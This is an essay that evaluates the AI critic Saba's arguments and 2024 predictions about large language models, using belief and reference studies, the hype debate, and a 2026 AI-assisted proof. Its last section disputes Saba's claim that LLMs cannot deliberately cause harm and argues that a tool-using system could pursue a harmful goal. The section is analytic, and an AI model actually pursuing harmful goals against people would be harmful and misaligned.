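In late 2024, Saba wrote in a post for Communications of the ACM, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, that LLMs will "never be able to perform high-level reasoning", however large they become. Two years earlier, he had questioned the word "never". In the post, he compares two robots that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has explicit rules for adding and multiplying, so it can handle any such sum and explain its answer. The other learned from examples, and Saba pictures its memory as a fuzzy lookup table that returns whatever is most similar to the question. He concludes that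 the second robot will fail on anything unlike its training data, and that LLMs can't plan or deeply understand language because both need rules that hold for every case.

The conclusion follows only if networks are lookup tables, which is the point in dispute. A network might instead learn a procedure for adding, perhaps an imperfect one, and apply it to numbers that were not in its training data.

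His evidence on planning comes from a puzzle with eight sliding tiles. He reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 never reached the target arrangement and made nonsensical moves. He invites readers to try any other pair of starting and final arrangements, but exactly half of all arrangements can't be reached from a given start, so a reader could easily set an impossible task. Nonsensical moves would count against the models even on an impossible puzzle, but he doesn't report the number of attempts.

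A model that can write and run programs could also solve the puzzle by writing a short search program. Saba could fairly answer that the program would then be doing the planning. His post ends by allowing for networks as one module among many, so a combined system fits his view better than the view that networks will do everything. But the word "never" already looks wrong for the systems people use. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models complete some technical tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

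### Newer evidence

No one appears to have published a rerun of Saba's examples on current models or a detailed reply to the 2024 test paper. His "never" post shows no reader comments. Larger studies by other researchers cover some of the same abilities, but seldom in the form he tested.

In his post, Saba repeats his claim that networks are "purely extensional", meaning that they deal only in values. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) found something close to the reverse in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*. They invented small worlds of six people and asked about phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". In one task, the answer was the person the phrase refers to, which is its reference. In the other, the answer was a formula for how the phrase picks out that person, friend(parent(amber)), which stands for its sense.

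| | Formula (sense) | Person (reference) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five language models | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| 32 people | 71.1% | 82.8% |

The models also answered longer questions than the people did, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Writing a formula is easier than judging a swap inside someone's beliefs, and in the plain English version a model can do it by rearranging the words and adding brackets. To block that shortcut, the researchers ran another version with arbitrary letters for the people and relations, where looking up a similar example would be little help. In this version, the models found the right person only 66.1% of the time, which is far better than guessing among six but well short of what Saba's first robot would manage. Evelo and colleagues conclude that LLMs lack a connection between words and the world, which is a serious criticism but a different one from Saba's.

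**Belief and knowledge.** In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, a user says "I believe that…" and the model has to confirm that the user holds the belief, whether or not it is true. According to Nature Asia, newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, because they corrected the user. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the drop was only 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones. Saba's examples are nearly all about other people's beliefs, so this part of the study is closer to his tests.

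Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, looked for the cause of the first-person failure. They put 1,000 statements, half of them false, to 10 openly available models with 18 different expressions of belief. The gap between true and false statements ran from 50 points for "I vaguely remember" to minus 14 for "I seriously doubt". When they told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". The models had often been judging whether the statement was true instead of answering the question asked. Nearly a fifth of the answers were still wrong, and the study includes no closed frontier models. Even so, the results show that a single wrong answer is weak evidence of whether a model lacks an ability or has misread the task.

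**Metonymy.** *ConMeC* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) collected 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and two people labeled whether a given noun stood for something else, as "dish" does for the food on it. GPT-4o got 82.6% right, but always answering "no" would score 71.4%, and GPT-4o identified only 59.7% of the metonymies. A version of BERT, the model whose name Saba used for the approach he opposed, got 86.6% right after training on the task. The task also requires less than Saba's tests, since the model doesn't have to say what the noun stands for. Both models are now old, and there seems to be no comparable test for copredication.

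Two people can use the same model and still disagree about screenshots like Saba's. If a model answers 97% of such questions correctly, a determined critic can still collect plenty of silly answers, and an admirer can collect many more good ones. To find out which of Saba's 30 examples the best models still get wrong, someone would have to ask each question many times in several wordings, ask people the same questions, and have someone other than Saba grade the answers.

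## What did he say about AI hype, and how have his predictions fared?

Saba blames the excitement about LLMs on greed and ignorance. Most of his predictions about where it will lead date from April 2024, when the Institute for Experiential AI published his written answers to audience questions. His forecast about scientific discovery has failed, and the bubble he expected to burst "soon" had not burst by late November 2026. Several of his other predictions are still open.

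### Whom he blames

In the BERTology essay, Saba complains about "misguided media hype" and the money technology giants spend on an "utterly flawed paradigm". People often asked him whether everyone else could be wrong. He said they could, and quoted Bertrand Russell's remark that an opinion's popularity is no evidence that it isn't absurd. Russell's point is true, but the companies could point to results as well as popularity.

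Saba kept complaining about wasted money after ChatGPT came out. In his December 2022 review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, he warned that companies were throwing resources "down the drain" on systems that "oversimplify and over-promise". When someone in his audience mentioned Elon Musk's prediction that AI would surpass all human intelligence within five years, in April 2024, Saba called the hype "unprecedented" and blamed greed and newcomers who "do not fully understand the tech".

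Saba is harshest about his own field. In *NLU Is Not NLP++*, he describes "so-called" experts who can load a machine-learning library, "massage the data" and train a few models, but have never heard of the classic puzzles about meaning. He says they have not read Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, or Richard Montague, who treated English as a formal language, and compares them to a physicist who has never heard of Newton or Einstein. He thinks the media hype has swept up new graduates, but he accuses senior researchers, whom he doesn't name, of creating it, including "some rock stars of AI today".

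Kenneth Church and Marjorie McShane give him some support. Church's 2007 paper *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* criticizes what had become of the statistical turn, and Saba, writing in The Gradient, calls it a must-read. Saba also quotes McShane repeating Church's observation that recent generations of language researchers have had too narrow an education in linguistics and in the history of their field. Church's opinion carries weight because he helped to start the movement he is criticizing. But a complaint about education doesn't show that statistical methods are irrelevant to understanding, and neither Church nor McShane makes that claim in the passages Saba quotes.

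The comparison with physics is also unfair, because a physicist who ignores Newton will get wrong answers, while researchers who ignored Frege built the systems that eventually scored about 90% on Winograd schemas. Knowing the older work still helps researchers find mistakes. Saba's tests about belief come from that tradition, and some exposed errors.

Saba's criticism of how researchers measure progress is weaker. In *Let's Be Objective about Large Language Models*, he says that "all current benchmarks" for LLMs rely on subjective tasks such as summarizing and translating. But Winograd schemas, which he had been writing about since 2018, each have one right answer.

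According to MLST's summary, Saba also complained that engineers try to hack their way through instead of working within the boundaries that scientists draw. But the people who built the LLMs he admired in the same interview had not waited for a scientific theory of language.

### Why researchers gave up hand-built knowledge

Researchers turned to statistics because symbolic language systems had failed to scale, not out of ignorance. Saba himself reports this failure in The Gradient.

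The Cyc project shows why scaling was hard. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense as explicit statements. From "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile", the program can conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements. But some people don't love their children, and few parents smile at seeing their child in a hospital bed. Each exception needs another rule, which may have its own exceptions. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling says in the article that trying to turn common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea".

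Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing prize, argued in a 2019 essay called "The bitter lesson" that researchers had repeatedly tried since the 1950s to build human insights about the world into computers, and that systems relying on large amounts of data and computing power had repeatedly beaten the systems they built. He still thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part to today's AI is "probably a mistake".

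But symbols can greatly reduce the training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, also quoted by Scientific American, built a system that answers questions such as whether the rubber object in a picture is behind the green one. A neural network recognizes the objects, then a symbolic program works out how they relate. Mao says a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needs 70,000. With only 7,000, hers gets 92% right. The method probably works so well because "behind" has a fairly exact meaning in such pictures, unlike most of the words in Cyc's statements about love.

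Saba partly accepts the lesson, since his 2023 proposal takes its symbols from language at scale instead of from experts.

### The 2024 predictions

| What Saba predicted in April 2024 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI bubble "will soon burst" | Failed |
| Another AI winter will follow if the hype continues | Undecided |
| Using LLMs in scientific discovery is "science fiction" | Failed |
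| AI can only retrieve software components and stitch them together | Failed |
| AI can never fully automate software development | Undecided |
| LLMs "will not be the source of our knowledge" | Failed |
| People will not rely on LLMs in "mission critical systems" | Undecided |
| "More sound technology" will replace LLMs | Undecided |
| Advanced AI will need a "modular society of mind" | Partly borne out |

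### The bubble

As evidence of a bubble, Saba wrote that investors had put $50 billion into AI over a few years and start-ups had generated only $3 billion in return. He attributed this to "new studies" without naming any. The gap is large, but whether AI is a bubble also depends on future profits. If income doubled every year, it would reach $48 billion in four years, but if it stayed at $3 billion, most of the investors would probably lose their money.

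Many people came to share his worry. In August 2025 a Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey found that 95% of companies' trial projects with generative AI were failing. A sell-off of technology shares followed, taking $1 trillion off the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to Fortune (2025). The index's five-day fall ended when the head of the US central bank hinted at lower interest rates. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had voiced alarm by that December. Even optimists such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai had acknowledged a bubble. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* describes OpenAI as worth half a trillion dollars while losing billions every month.

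But the boom continued. On 21 November 2026, in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) called it the most expensive boom in history and Anthropic's stock-market offering the biggest. More than two and a half years had passed since Saba's forecast, too long to count as "soon". Saba may still be right that investors have paid too much.

Saba feared an AI winter, a period when money and interest drain away from the field, "if we do not stop the misguided hype". According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, enthusiasm for expert systems and a flood of public money drove the boom of the 1980s, which ended in the best-known AI winter. This precedent is awkward for Saba because expert systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols, were much closer to what he wants than to an LLM. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares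 that boom with today's and notes that busts hurt research funding as well as commercial investment. A crash could therefore cut funding for Saba's own line of research.

It would also say little about whether LLMs understand language. Shares in internet companies collapsed in 2000, and the internet kept growing.

### Scientific discovery

Someone asked Saba where AI for mathematical reasoning would be in two to five years. The question named three models, including Galactica, which Meta had trained on scientific papers. He replied that using LLMs in scientific discovery was "science fiction".

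Two years and seven months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which have no smaller factors except 1. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many lie below any given number (there are 25 below 100, for example). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what amounts to a tight limit on the formula's error.

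MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with a simpler setting and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

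That same week, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a second result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Williams calls it stronger than the one OpenAI released in September.

Saba's prediction was wrong even if a human guided the LLM, because his answer was about *using* LLMs in discovery, and Alpöge used one to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Whether mathematics counts as science doesn't matter here, because the question was about mathematics.

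The proof does fit one of Saba's older complaints, that nobody can explain what these models produce. Romero reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but may need years to understand why.

### Software

Asked about automated programming, Saba told the Institute for Experiential AI's audience that AI could only be an "aid" to engineers. He said it could retrieve relevant components and combine them, but could "NEVER" produce a novel solution to a novel problem from scratch, because that takes human intuition.

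The Riemann proof counts against this too, since a Lean proof is a computer program. Claude could not have retrieved a proof of the hypothesis, because none existed. The new proof builds on known results, but so does nearly every proof by a person, so if that is stitching, human mathematicians do it too. METR found that public models complete some technical tasks that take skilled people more than a day, which also suggests that the models do more than fetch old code.

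*Full* automation is still undecided. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the search, and somebody has to decide what an ordinary program is for. Saba also allowed that AI might achieve full automation one day if it acquired "intuition" and "true 'creativity'". He gave no test for either, so he could answer any counterexample by saying that the AI had acquired them.

### Knowledge and replacement

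Saba predicted that LLMs would not be "the source of our knowledge" and that people would not rely on their answers in "mission critical systems". He expected people to get facts from databases, manuals and similar sources, through a program that truly understood language. Many people now ask chatbots everyday factual questions, so the first prediction has failed, though he may have meant it as advice against using LLMs this way.

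The second half depends on what counts as relying on a model. Mathematicians got the Riemann proof from an LLM, but they trust it because separate programs checked it. If a hospital or bank used a model with something dependable checking every answer, Saba could reasonably say that they were relying on the checker. He also doesn't say which systems count as critical.

His prediction that sounder technology will replace LLMs has no date, so it can't be proved wrong yet. When someone asked how long symbolic LLMs would take, he said he hoped not long, because he was working on them. His published papers up to May 2024 describe no working system. Others also think something more is needed. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. According to Scientific American, the vast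 majority said no, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary.

### A society of modules

Saba's most successful forecast is about how advanced AI systems will be structured. He told the Institute for Experiential AI's audience that AI needs a "modular society of mind", a phrase that recalls Marvin Minsky's theory of the mind as a large collection of simple parts. The system would combine neural and symbolic methods across highly specialized modules, not within any one module.

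An LLM and a proof checker together form a hybrid much like this. The LLM is a neural network that suggests steps, and the checker is a symbolic program that accepts only steps that follow from the rules. Program-Aided Language, another design that Scientific American describes, uses an LLM to turn a question into Python code. A computer runs the code, then the LLM puts the result back into ordinary language. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural and symbolic methods in its search. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to examine, so a neural network picked out promising moves and the program searched only those.

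The match is only partial because the LLM reads the question, chooses what to try and writes the code or the proof, so it is hardly a specialized module. Saba wanted symbolic modules to handle understanding, planning and common sense, using an explicit account of the world. A proof checker has no information about suitcases or waiters, and it can't work out what to try next. Saba was right that neural networks would work better alongside symbolic programs, but he expected those programs to do far more than they do now.

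### Existential risk

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a CACM post published after GPT-4's release, Saba calls the fear that AI could destroy humanity "bad science fiction". Aunt Edna was the philosopher Jerry Fodor's name for an ordinary person with common sense. In Saba's version, she panics when a device on her daughter's coffee table plays music on request. She calms down, then hears on the news that the pioneers of AI are frightened too.

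He sets aside the harm that people could do with AI, as they might with a knife, and considers only a machine that decides to do harm itself. His argument has five steps:

1. To cause harm deliberately, a system needs a plan made up of smaller goals.
2. Before it moves on to the second goal, it must know that it has achieved the first.
3. To know that, it must be able to tell what has become true.
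4. LLMs can't tell what is true.
5. Therefore LLMs can't deliberately cause harm.

If this argument worked, it would also show that an LLM could never finish a long programming task, since harmless plans have steps too. The mistake is in step 4. A system can follow a plan without judging truth in general; it only has to check particular facts, such as whether a file exists or a test has passed. Saba calls LLMs "passive", which is fair when a model only produces text, but developers now connect models to tools that run commands and return the results.

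He also argues that a machine would need beliefs, desires and intentions to be dangerous, and that current systems have none. It is hard to say whether they have any, but a chess program can beat a grandmaster without wanting anything in the human sense. A machine might likewise pursue a harmful goal without being aware of it.

His conclusion covers any superintelligent AI, although his evidence concerns the LLMs of the time. In his 2022 review, he had refused to call human-level AI impossible. He wrote that new mathematics might describe the mind, and that people might build a mind even without it, quoting John McCarthy's remark that we can build systems we cannot understand. If McCarthy was right, it is hard to see why such a system would have to be harmless.
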